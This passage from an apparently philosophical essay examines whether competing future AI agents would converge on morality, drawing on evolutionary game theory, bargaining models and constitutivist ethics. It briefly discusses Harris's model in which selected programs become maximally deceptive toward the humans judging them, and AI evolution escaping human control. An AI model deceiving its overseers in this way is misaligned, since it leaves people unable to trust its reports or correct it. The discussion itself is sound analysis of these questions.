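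If taking morality seriously helps agents avoid disasters, moral accuracy could be an advantage in the long run even if it is a disadvantage in most rounds. A commenter on Buhler's first essay similarly suggests that civilisations looking for the moral truth have a reason to avoid extinction, to keep looking. The covariance would also be positive if, as Wei Dai suggests, powerful civilisations need to be good at philosophy. But these advantages would not apply equally to every part of morality, since mistakes about when to start a war are more likely to destroy the agents who make them than mistakes about animals are.

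### Where selection might be weak

Even if moral accuracy is a disadvantage, selection against it may be weak in most places. Hanson predicted that colonists at the leading edge of an expanding civilisation would come to value whatever kept them there. But a commenter on Buhler's first essay points out that most people will eventually live far behind the frontier, where they no longer have to compete to expand. If settled space is a ball, the outermost 1 percent of its radius contains only about 3 percent of its volume.

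People in the interior would still be descended disproportionately from fast expanders, so they would probably begin with the values that won the race. Weaker competition would only reduce the disadvantage to agents of recovering concern for animals through reflection. It would not restore that concern by itself. The commenter also expects selection in the interior to favour long-term survival and efficient use of materials.

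Competition at one level can also limit competition at another. A civilisation whose members spend everything on fighting each other has nothing left for expansion or, as the commenter put it, "cancer cells don't build spaceships". Buhler was not persuaded, replying that whoever is keenest on colonising space will still colonise more of it.

Bostrom's argument suggests that this limit does little to protect moral accuracy. Suppose one country restrains competition among its own citizens so that they can enjoy leisure, make art or treat animals kindly. Unless this also makes the country more productive, rivals that don't do the same will outgrow it. The country might even abandon its policies earlier because it expects to fall behind. Competition between groups may discourage members from harming their own group, but it also penalises groups that put resources into anything that doesn't help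 them compete.

A third possibility is that values become so stable that selection has little variation to act on. Future agents might use error-correcting codes to copy themselves almost perfectly. But Bostrom thinks new variants would still arise as agents learned, upgraded themselves and combined their abilities in unexpected ways. Preventing this might require a society that banned experiments and never changed, which he finds undesirable in itself.

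Stable values would also have to include good ones that could survive the competition. If the first colonists already have different values, selection can act on those differences even if no new ones arise. The commenter who raises this possibility accepts that most people would end up about as expansionist as the most expansionist of the original colonists. That outcome could still be reassuring, because even those colonists might not be very expansionist.

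Harris proves something similar about programs that design their own successors. Suppose there is a limit to how fit any program can be, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Almost the whole population then ends up close to the highest fitness any program can reach. Locking preserves values perfectly, but the values that come to dominate are those the fittest programs happen to have.

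### Who decides which agents get copied

How far these arguments apply to AI depends on how closely its development resembles natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find Hendrycks's argument unconvincing as it stands, and note that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Boudry also discusses the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). If engineers redesign every new model, much of the change in its values will come from the second term of the Price equation rather than from selection. These redesigns could easily outweigh a loss of 0.0095 per round, but they could also make the agents' values worse.

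*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, published by The Brighter Side of News, reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that describes AI systems able to replicate, vary and undergo selection. The researchers warn that if this process escapes tight human control, it could begin a new stage in evolution.

As long as humans choose which agents to copy, they could try to choose the ones with the best values. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts, one from being useful and one from deceiving the people who judge usefulness. If programs can maximise both at once, then under the conditions that make fitness converge, the population evolves to be as useful and as deceptive as possible. Similarly, judges who reward agents for good values might get agents that have good values but are also very skilled at exaggerating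 them.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that deceiving human judges brings no advantage. This could work for programming or mathematics, but not for moral accuracy, because there is no agreed way to test it.

Bostrom proposes changing the rules of the competition. A government could tax agents that outsource everything and subsidise ones that live in ways we value. In the numerical example, a tax that reduced each less accurate agent's output by a tenth of a copy would remove their whole advantage. Bostrom thinks only a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level with no outside rivals, could keep this up. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a widely shared moral code that enforced itself.

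A singleton could certainly make some values fitter than others. To make accurate values fitter, it would have to know which values were accurate, and in practice it would probably subsidise agents that agreed with it. Selection would start to favour moral accuracy if the singleton's founders cared about animals and were right to. But if the successors founded it, it might tax an agent that began to care about animals.

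## Would competing agents converge on cooperative norms?

Competing agents can make rules for one another without a singleton, as the successors do when they keep promises to their equals. If almost any group of competing agents would settle on similar rules, we should expect some convergence whether or not moral realism is true. Some philosophers go further and think that morality consists of the rules such agents would settle on.

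### Why cooperation can pay

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents will both defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3.

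Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − δ) units in total, while one that defects immediately can expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. If δ is 0.8, for example, cooperation brings 15 units and defection 9. Reputation has a similar effect on agents that never meet twice, because a cheated agent can warn others.

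However, repeated interaction can support bad rules as easily as good ones. Firms that boycott cheats could also boycott any firm that refuses to mistreat animals, which would give each firm a reason to mistreat animals.

Agents can also cooperate by committing themselves in advance. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version for software in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's (mentioned in Ao and Wu, 2026, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*). If my program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, you do best to submit a copy, even if we play only once.

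Finally, cooperators do better if they mostly meet one another. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. With the payoffs above, cooperators outperform defectors in any mixture of the two if r is at least 1/2, and do worse in any mixture if r is below 1/3.

### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that moral rules are limits on self-interest that rational, self-interested agents would accept because everyone gains from them. He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who defect whenever it benefits them, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. He thought a rational agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser, provided agents can judge one another's characters fairly well.

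How reliably constrained agents must recognise each other depends on the payoffs. Suppose half the population is constrained and half is straightforward. Two constrained agents recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. With probability q, a constrained agent mistakes a straightforward one for a constrained one and is exploited. With the payoffs above, constrained agents do better than straightforward ones only if p is more than 2.5 times q.

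Agents may also learn to fake a good character. The economist Robert Frank suggested that a conscience is useful partly because other people can see signs of it, but he recognised that selfish people could imitate them. According to Ao and Wu, later work by Robson and Samuelson suggests that such imitation could lead to an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics. AI agents that could inspect each other's code might avoid this problem if the code they showed was the code they ran.

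The economist Ken Binmore also bases morality on self-interest but gives fairness a different role. He regards social life as a repeated game with many stable outcomes, some much better for one person than another. He thinks people evolved norms of fairness because these let them settle on one of the outcomes without a fight. Neither Gauthier nor Binmore is a realist in the strict sense, since both think that what is right depends on what the agents would accept. Still, if they are correct, we might expect very different agents to arrive at similar rules, although it is less obvious that those rules would be fair.

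### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a game that John Nash introduced to study how fairness could evolve. Two players each demand a share of a cake without consulting the other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Skyrms's simplest version has three possible demands, and the table shows one player's share for each combination.

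| Own demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Players pair up at random, leave offspring in proportion to the cake they get, and pass on their demands. If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A mutant that demands two-thirds gets nothing, and one that demands a third gets only a third, so neither can spread. No other single demand is stable in this way.

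But a population split evenly between greedy and modest players is stable too. Modest players always get a third. Greedy players get two-thirds when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, which also averages a third. Someone who demanded half would succeed only against the modest players and would average a quarter. So a few fair players can't spread through the population, even though a third of the cake is wasted on average and everyone would do better if they all demanded half.

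The outcome depends on the population's starting proportions. If half the players are modest, a sixth fair and a third greedy, all three types get a third of the resource on average, so the proportions stay the same. Replacing a few greedy players with fair ones moves the population towards equal division, while replacing a few fair players with greedy ones moves it towards a mixture of modest and greedy players. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced Skyrms's results with a different model. More starting points led to equal division, but a substantial share led to the mixture.

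*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) gives figures for a version in which players divide ten dimes. Out of 100,000 random starting points, 62,209 led to equal division. Another 27,469 led to a mixture of players who demand four dimes and players who demand six, and nearly all the rest led to more unequal mixtures. With finer or coarser divisions of the money, between 57 and 63 percent of starting points led to equal division, so fairness was more likely than not but far from inevitable.

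Players settle on equal division much more often when they bargain with neighbours rather than strangers. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with the eight players around it and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of trials, after about 16 rounds on average. Fair players in the middle of a cluster always get half, so players at its edge copy them. When players instead had eight new random partners each round, equal division took over only about 70 percent of the time.

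Skyrms also found that fairness almost always wins if players are somewhat more likely than chance to meet their own type. It is enough for players to be paired with their own type 20 percent of the time and at random otherwise, so that a type making up 30 percent of the population meets itself 44 percent of the time. D'Arms and colleagues question whether we should expect this kind of sorting, because greedy players have good reason to avoid each other and look for modest players.

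Other changes to the model can also matter. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* reports very different results when players inherit their demands through sexual reproduction, though this matters less for successors that copy themselves. *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario, 2024) finds that unfair conventions can emerge even in fair settings.

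The game also assumes that nobody can tell the players apart. If the successors could see which lineages were older, they might settle on a rule that older lineages demand two-thirds and newer ones a third. This rule wastes nothing, and no agent could gain by breaking it alone, since a newer agent that demanded half would get nothing. The rule would be a cooperative norm, but few people would call it just.

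### When selection favours partly Kantian agents

The models so far select for behaviour. Selection can also act on the preferences behind it, as Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, showed. In their model, agents do whatever best satisfies their own preferences, but the material payoffs decide which preferences spread. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences. They found that selection favours agents who choose an action x, when the other agent chooses y, to maximise

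(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the other does y. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would get if everyone acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's rule that you should act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with κ above 1/2 cooperates whatever it expects the other to do.

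The degree of morality that selection favours equals the degree of sorting in the population, which is roughly how much more likely agents of the common type are than rare mutants to meet an agent of the common type. The degree of sorting is 1/2 between siblings. It is 0 if agents meet entirely at random, in which case selection favours pure selfishness.

This gives some reason to expect the successors to be partly Kantian towards one another, since copies of the same agent might do much of their business together. But Alger and Weibull measure the consequences of a rule by the payoffs of the agents who follow it. An agent with κ equal to 1 would therefore keep animals in tiny cages, because every firm would have lower costs if they all did so.

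Alger and Weibull take the sorting as given, but *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets agents choose their partners. It finds that selection favours a preference for one's own kind together with a concern for efficiency. If agents can't see each other's preferences, only a stronger favouritism, which the paper calls parochialism, will prevail. So agents might become very cooperative within their own group without becoming any kinder to outsiders.

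### Hunter-gatherers played by language models

Agents in these models do not talk, remember individuals or misjudge them. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) added all three by having a language model, GPT-5-mini, play each member of a simulated hunter-gatherer society. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each simulation began with eight agents, two each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves.

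The researchers ran 20 simulations in four settings and recorded which types were still alive after 80 steps. More than one type could survive a run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
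| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Universal and reciprocal agents had the most stable results, and selfish ones did badly. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed one another because each expected no help from the others. Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful, partly because they accepted help from universal agents and used what they saved to support their own children.

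Zhou and colleagues think universal agents have an advantage when others are hard to judge, because they don't waste time on judging and other agents don't mistake them for enemies. The runs with hidden types fit this explanation. The runs with less time to talk fit it less well, since reciprocal agents survived in three of those and universal agents in only two. Each setting had four runs, so one different result could change the order.

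We also learn little from the experiment about which values would arise. The researchers assigned each agent's type in its prompt, and children inherited their parents' type unchanged. Selection could make a type more or less common, but no agent could develop a new morality or be persuaded to abandon its old one. The language model had also learned from human writing, which contains much advice about cooperation, so its agents may have cooperated unusually easily.

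The universal agents cared about every member of their society, but they were not universal in every sense, since they hunted animals for food like the other agents. Cooperation helped them survive partly because groups were better at hunting.

### AI agents that cannot cheat

Ao and Wu reach a more pessimistic result. They model people who choose AI agents to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Each person can see which kind of AI the other has chosen, but not the other's preferences. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but defect if they think the other person probably will.

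Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs above and suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 extra units to conditional cooperators. Without moral AI, these people won't risk cooperating unless they make up at least half the population. If they make up 40 percent, everyone defects and gets 1 unit.

Moral AI solves this problem at first. Someone who uses it has visibly given up the chance to cheat, so conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate with them. Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 70 percent of the conditional cooperators in this population would choose moral AI. But selfish people keep their unconstrained AI and exploit the moral AI users. Conditional cooperators now get about 1.3 units on average, and selfish people get about 2.1. Everyone is better off than before, but selfish people gain more, so their preferences spread.

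As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them find moral AI worth the risk. Their share of the population falls towards one-sixth, where demand for moral AI disappears and everyone defects again. Without moral AI, the population would have stayed at 40 percent conditional cooperators, so moral AI makes the population more selfish and, in the end, produces no more cooperation than before.

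Hendrycks argued that constrained AI agents would lose to unconstrained ones because they have fewer options. In Ao and Wu's model, having fewer options makes moral AI attractive, but it loses because it changes the population of users, whose preferences evolve while the AI systems stay the same. Small imperfections don't prevent this. If people can see the other side's AI only 80 percent of the time, the decline stops a little earlier, at about 21 percent. If moral AI occasionally lets its user cheat, the decline can go slightly further, because this makes moral AI more attractive.

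The result can change if people are free to refuse a deal. Suppose everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would find no partners, so selfish people use moral AI too. Everyone gets 3 units, and selection no longer favours selfish preferences. But Ao and Wu also find stable patterns in which selfish people still do better, and none in which conditional cooperators do. The right to refuse may stop the decline but would not reverse it.

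Even in the best case, people converge on behaviour rather than on values. The selfish users cooperate as reliably as everyone else, but they would cheat if they could get away with it. Their cooperation also depends on others being able to refuse to deal with them, which a farmed chicken cannot do.

### Rules that any civilisation might guess

The norms of very different civilisations might still overlap in important ways. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) starts from an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people have to meet in Paris but can't communicate, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Critch asks whether members of all sorts of successful civilisations would call stealing good or bad if they had to choose one and were all trying to give the same answer.

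Critch thinks very different civilisations would say that stealing is bad. Any civilisation needs some stable expectations about who controls what, and it is hard to imagine one that flourishes while encouraging theft. This argument is short enough for very different minds to discover, and each could expect the others to discover it too. Critch gives similar arguments for honesty and for trade that benefits both sides, and he thinks such rules apply between groups as well as within them. He stresses that he is predicting their answer, not showing that stealing really is bad. A civilisation might also know the answer and steal anyway.

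Commenters on the post doubted that other civilisations would ask the question in this form. One suggested that some would consider it bad to steal from their own group but good to steal from outsiders. Critch replied that groups also belong to larger systems, which theft between groups would damage. Another commenter pointed out that people who write software with AI agents constantly shut the agents down and take back their resources. A civilisation of agents that all served one superintelligence might work like this throughout and see nothing wrong with taking resources without permission.

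This second objection seems stronger to me, because Critch's argument assumes agents with separate plans to protect. The argument may well apply to the successors, who run competing firms, but it wouldn't help animals much. Critch defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem "capable of mutual coordination", and he explicitly excludes stable predation and parasitism. So the successors could agree with the rest of the universe that stealing is bad and still run factory farms.

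### Paperclips, staples and the powerless

Cotton-Barratt's paperclip makers and staple makers could both accept Critch's rules and trade steel for machinery, but they would still be willing to turn a rainforest into paperclips or staples. If morality includes what is worth pursuing for its own sake, as most people think, the two societies have agreed on only part of morality.

The terms of their agreement may also depend on force. Suppose the paperclip makers and staple makers have 100 tonnes of steel to divide. A war would destroy 20 tonnes, and the paperclip makers would have a 70 percent chance of winning the rest. On average, fighting would get the paperclip makers 56 tonnes and the staple makers 24. If they avoid the war and share the 20 tonnes they save equally, they get 66 and 34. If the paperclip makers then build a weapon that guarantees victory, the same reasoning gives them 90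 and the staple makers 10. If the weapon also lets them win without destroying any steel, the staple makers get nothing. It is hard to believe that a new weapon could change what is fair by this much.

Gauthier tried to keep threats out of the bargain. He argued that agents should start bargaining from what each would have if nobody had made themselves better off by making others worse off, and that people have little reason to keep an agreement they were forced into. This starting point would protect the staple makers if the paperclip makers needed their willing cooperation. But self-interested agents who can win a war without losing anything don't need that cooperation, so it is unclear why they would accept Gauthier's starting point.

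Beings that can neither offer anything nor threaten anyone are in an even worse position. David Hume imagined creatures that lived among humans and could reason, but were too weak to resist them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. Gauthier accepted a similar consequence of his own theory, that animals and people with the most severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Most people who reject that consequence rely on some other moral standard. Sterelny and Fraser hold that moral truths are the best rules for cooperation. Someone who shares their view can say that the successors have discovered part of morality, but would find it hard to explain what the successors have missed.

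A defender of the bargain can reply that even strong agents have reasons to protect the weak. A successor that is powerful today may be helpless in a hundred rounds. If it has a 10 percent chance of becoming helpless and would then lose 100 units to stronger agents, a reliable rule against robbing the helpless is worth about 10 units to it now. The strong might follow such a rule because anyone who robbed a former partner would scare away current partners. If humans helped to establish the rule while they still had something to bargain with, it might continue to protect them afterwards.

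Self-interested agents might agree to protect the weak in case they became weak themselves. This is probably the best hope that self-interest offers to the powerless, but the rule might not survive among agents who were confident of staying strong. It would also cover only the kinds of weakness that the successors feared for themselves. It could protect those who lost their money or computers, but it would not protect chickens, because a successor could not become one.

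## Are there norms that no surviving agent could escape?

A bargain protects only those who might matter to the bargainers. Some philosophers have looked for norms that would bind even an agent that needed nobody's cooperation, and they often explain the idea with chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, so anyone who plays has a standard to meet. Someone who overlooks a threat to their king is playing badly, but someone who ignores checkmate and moves the pieces to make pretty patterns isn't playing chess at all.

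Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. The general argument goes like this:

1. Every agent has to act.
2. Acting has a built-in aim or standard, as playing chess does.
3. So that standard applies to every agent.

People who are bored with chess can stop playing, but nobody can choose to stop acting, because choosing to do nothing is still a choice. If the standard for acting turned out to be moral, it would apply to the successor population however much competition had changed its values. Ferrero adds in *Constitutivism, Moral* that constitutivists can avoid the problems of moral realism, since they don't need moral facts that hold independently of what agents are like.

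### What do all agents aim at?

Christine Korsgaard has developed the most ambitious version of constitutivism. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011) sets out and criticises the argument of her book *Self-Constitution*. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to make yourself the cause of something. You therefore have to take effective means to your end, and you have to be the one who acts, rather than some force inside you. A craving, for example, can move your hand towards a cigarette before you have decided anything.

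Korsgaard follows Plato in comparing a person to a state. A Canadian pundit's demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology is one person's opinion, but the same demand from the foreign minister is Canada's, because Canada's constitution lets the minister speak for the country. Similarly, an action belongs to the whole person only if it comes from an inner constitution that gives reason the final say over desires. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), Korsgaard concludes that an action is good if the person chooses it in a way that unifies them.

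Her earlier work goes from there to morality in roughly these steps:

1. People can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by relying on some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a doctor or a citizen.
3. They could give up any one of these identities, but if they gave up all of them, they would have no reason to do anything.
4. So anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, meaning the capacity to choose for reasons that makes them need such identities.
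5. Reasons are not private, so they must value humanity in everyone else too.

Korsgaard thinks people also have obligations to animals, partly because people have to value their own animal nature. The successors are software, so they have no animal nature to value. Even if all five steps are right, the successors might owe respect to humans and to one another, but we might need a different argument to show that they owe anything to chickens.

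J. David Velleman suggests a more modest aim, self-understanding. In one of his examples, you are walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly realise you don't know what you are doing there. You would probably stop until you remembered. Velleman thinks agents are always trying to do things that make sense to them. The philosopher Phil Clark describes Velleman's strategy as explaining first how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. The support seems fairly loose, because an immoral life can still make sense to the person living it, as it would to an embezzler who knows exactly why he steals.

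Paul Katsafanas takes his version from Nietzsche and attributes two aims to every agent. One is to act in ways that the agent approves of and would still approve of after learning more about its own motives. The other is Nietzsche's will to power, which Katsafanas interprets as seeking out resistance and overcoming it. Mountain climbers, for example, want the difficulty of the climb as well as the summit, which they could reach by cable car. Katsafanas uses these aims to criticise particular values rather than to derive a complete morality. The successors might do rather well by his standards, since they approve of what they have become and spend their time overcoming competitors.

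These philosophers all claim to have found an aim that nobody can avoid having, yet they disagree about what it is. Such an aim might still exist, since people can be wrong about their own minds. But the disagreement suggests that any such aim is either hard to detect or too vague to guide agents much.

### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch, whose third-factor reply started from the value of survival, objects to every version of constitutivism. The rules of chess set out how to play but give nobody a reason to start, and Enoch thinks the same is true of the standards of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aim that the constitutivist considers essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells it that it can't act without trying to unify itself, the shmagent can reply that it doesn't care about acting and is content to "shmact". To persuade it, she would need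 a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and the standards of agency can't supply one. There would then be at least one reason that constitutivism could not explain.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other activity, since playing chess, cooking and running a firm are all ways of acting. Second, it includes thinking about whether to continue. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether the game is worthwhile, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because only agents weigh reasons. Even someone contemplating suicide is still asking what they have most reason to do.

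Velleman gives a similar reply. On this view, a shmagent that argues with Korsgaard is already an agent. There may be things that are indifferent to the standards of agency, but they can't object to anything. Ferrero says that if one of them produced the sounds of Enoch's speech, it would be no more of a threat than a parrot trained to recite it.

Enoch answered in 2011 that the sceptic doesn't have to be a real person. Suppose a philosopher argues in a paper that writing papers, rather than books, corrupts people's thinking. She may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to answer her argument. Enoch also denies that being stuck with an aim makes it worth having. He describes himself as a grudging patriot who is moved by his country's flag and its tennis results. He thinks he shouldn't care about these things, but he has tried and failed to stop.

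Ferrero's reply seems to work against anyone who claims to ask the question from outside agency. But agents can still ask it from inside, and Ferrero accepts that constitutivism doesn't guarantee them a favourable answer. If an agent discovered that it had no reason to be an agent, deliberately giving up agency in response would itself be an exercise of agency. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) argues that constitutivists don't need a favourable answer, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to do particular things even if they had no further reason to be agents.

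### How much does being an agent commit you to?

Even if agency has inescapable standards, they may have nothing to do with other people. Street distinguishes two kinds of constructivists, who agree that a person's reasons depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things. Kantian constructivists think some moral conclusions follow from this standpoint alone, so that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing humanity. Humean constructivists, including Street, think the standpoint fixes only the form of valuing, and that the content comes from whatever the agent happens to value.

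Someone may claim to want above all to reach Rome today, know that only a plane will get them there, and still see no reason to take one. A Humean can say that this person doesn't really have that aim, but not that they ought to want to go to Rome, or that the coherent Caligula is making a mistake. Korsgaard, a Kantian in this sense, has to find a mistake in Caligula's reasoning.

Much depends on a step in her argument that Garnett examines closely. Suppose she is right that agents must act on general principles, so that if I have a reason to do something, anyone in a similar situation has a similar reason. Suppose also that you and I both want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you to get it. I must then admit that you have a reason to shoot me, but I can admit this and still try to shoot you first without being inconsistent.

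To rule this out, Korsgaard has to show that reasons are public, meaning that your reasons count for me as well as for you. Her argument starts from what unifies a person over time. She uses Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document now that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In Korsgaard's view, he is at war with himself because he treats his older self's reasons only as obstacles. She thinks that people have to share reasons with their past and future selves to be unified agents, and that reasons that can be shared in this way are not private.

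Garnett doubts that unity requires public reasons. The nobleman might think that every nobleman ought to give his land to his own peasants. He could then criticise his older self for keeping the land, and he wouldn't have to treat anyone else's reasons as his own. Even a virtuous person who expected to lose their moral judgement might have a duty to plot against their future self, so the young nobleman's conflict with his older self doesn't by itself show that he has gone wrong.

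Successors widen the gap in Korsgaard's argument. An agent that runs for years and copies itself needs to share plans with its later versions, and probably with some of its copies. It could treat their reasons as its own and everyone else's as obstacles. This would unify the agent, and perhaps its whole lineage, without giving it any concern for outsiders.

### What competition does to incoherent agents

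Selection can enforce some standards whether or not constitutivists can justify them. Suppose a successor prefers a warehouse in Oslo to one in Lagos, Lima to Oslo, and Lagos to Lima, and will pay 1 unit for each swap. If it starts with the Lagos warehouse, a trader can swap that for the Oslo one, then the Lima one, then the Lagos one again, leaving the successor with the same warehouse and 3 fewer units. If traders keep making such offers, agents with preferences like these will become rare.

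Keeping to a plan matters too. An agent that has a 10 percent chance of losing track of its plan at each of ten steps will finish only about 35 percent of its projects. With a 1 percent chance at each step, it will finish about 90 percent, and with a 0.1 percent chance, 99 percent. If getting from 1 percent to 0.1 percent required checking that used up more than about 9 percent of the agent's output, selection would favour the agent with the 1 percent chance. So competition should produce agents that are coherent enough to get things done, but not perfectly coherent.

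This kind of coherence also differs from Korsgaard's idea of unity. One of her examples is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but goes out for a walk. He stops for a book in a shop window, leaves to have a beer with a friend, then gets a headache in the noisy bar and goes home without having studied, seen the book or drunk the beer. Korsgaard considers him disunified, but she thinks a tyrant who ruthlessly pursues a single aim is even worse. Garnett points out that the tyrant is the more committed of the two. Competition between firms would reverse Korsgaard's ranking, since a firm run by Jeremy would soon go bankrupt, while one run by the tyrant might take over the market.

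Norms that an agent must follow to be an agent at all differ from habits that only help it survive. Something that never took any means to any end would not be an agent, even in a world without competition. Backing up its memory may help an agent survive, but it would still be an agent if it never did so. Even self-preservation is only a habit in this sense, because someone who dies for a cause may be choosing the best means to their end.

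| Standard | What would something that always ignored it be? | Would competition favour following it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking means to one's ends | Not an agent | Almost always |
| Keeping plans consistent over time | At most an agent from moment to moment | Usually, until checking costs too much |
| Protecting one's own existence | An agent that may not last | Usually, unless making copies pays better |
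| Keeping promises to equals | A dishonest agent | If cheats lose trading partners |
| Caring about animals | An agent, unless an argument like Korsgaard's succeeds | Not if it only uses up resources |

### Survivors that are not agents

Competition does not even guarantee that the survivors will be agents. A virus copies itself very successfully without choosing anything, so a norm that binds all agents doesn't apply to it. Ferrero would not count a virus as a threat to constitutivism, because it can't argue that it has no reason to be an agent. But the question here is what the future will contain, and things that can't argue may still spread. A program that recited Enoch's speech without understanding it would not be raising a real objection, but it could still control most of the world's computers.

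A firm made of simple parts is a less clear case. Its parts might buy when prices fall, copy whatever sold well last month and cancel contracts that lose money, with nothing in charge of the whole. In one experiment, researchers gave each chess piece its own drives and only local information, then used an evolutionary algorithm to improve the pieces' behaviour. The best teams played about as well as a human novice, without a central player. A firm could similarly be profitable while being what Korsgaard calls a "mere heap" of impulses.

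She could reply that the firm is an agent if it has rules about which part can commit the whole. This is plausible, since people already treat companies as able to make promises. But almost any rules could unify the firm. A charter that required it to sign every profitable contract would unify it as well as one that required it to respect humanity. And if central decision-making were a net disadvantage, selection might break the successors up into parts that no longer decided anything together, much as Bostrom's uploads handed their decisions to specialised modules. The successors would then no longer be agents, so the norms of agency would not apply to them.

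### The coherent exploiter

A perfectly coherent agent that exploits others is a harder case for Korsgaard. Suppose one successor runs a thousand firms. It sticks to its plans, learns from its mistakes and deals honestly with anyone who can retaliate. It also creates digital workers that suffer, because suffering workers are slightly cheaper. It knows why it does this and would do the same after any amount of reflection. It makes sense to itself, as Velleman requires, and it has overcome plenty of resistance.

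Korsgaard has to say that an agent that exploits its workers is less unified than it looks. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard's theory cannot adequately account for evil. Korsgaard can call the exploiter defective because it doesn't treat its workers' reasons as reasons for itself, but this assumes that reasons are public, which her argument from unity was meant to establish. If "unified" just means respecting others, selection for consistent plans gives us no reason to expect the survivors to be unified.

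The constitutivist would have a better case if exploiting others made agents worse at pursuing their own aims. This is partly true of humans. A slaveholder who feels sympathy for the people he owns may have to lie to himself about what they feel, and someone who lies to himself about one thing may make mistakes about others. If every exploiter had this problem, competition would favour decent agents for the same reason that it favours consistent ones. But a successor that has never felt sympathy has no need to lie to itself, so it can measure its workers' suffering accurately and use the figures to cut costs.

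## Knowing what is right without being moved by it

The successor that exploits its digital workers may know that most humans would call its conduct wrong, and it may even use the word "wrong" itself. If competing agents discover the moral truth, the discovery helps only if it changes how they act, and philosophers disagree about whether discovering a moral truth necessarily changes how an agent acts.

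### Two views of moral judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines internalism as the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists deny that this motivation is part of what it is to make a moral judgement, but they can accept that moral judgements move nearly everybody, perhaps because sympathy is a deep part of human nature.

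Internalists accept that other desires can outweigh moral motivation. Mackie attributed a much stronger view to Plato, that people who know what is good will pursue it whatever else they want, but contemporary philosophers reject this. So even if internalism is true, a successor could sincerely judge that it ought to help animals, have a slight desire to help them, and still spend nothing on them because it wants growth a thousand times more.

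### People who are not moved

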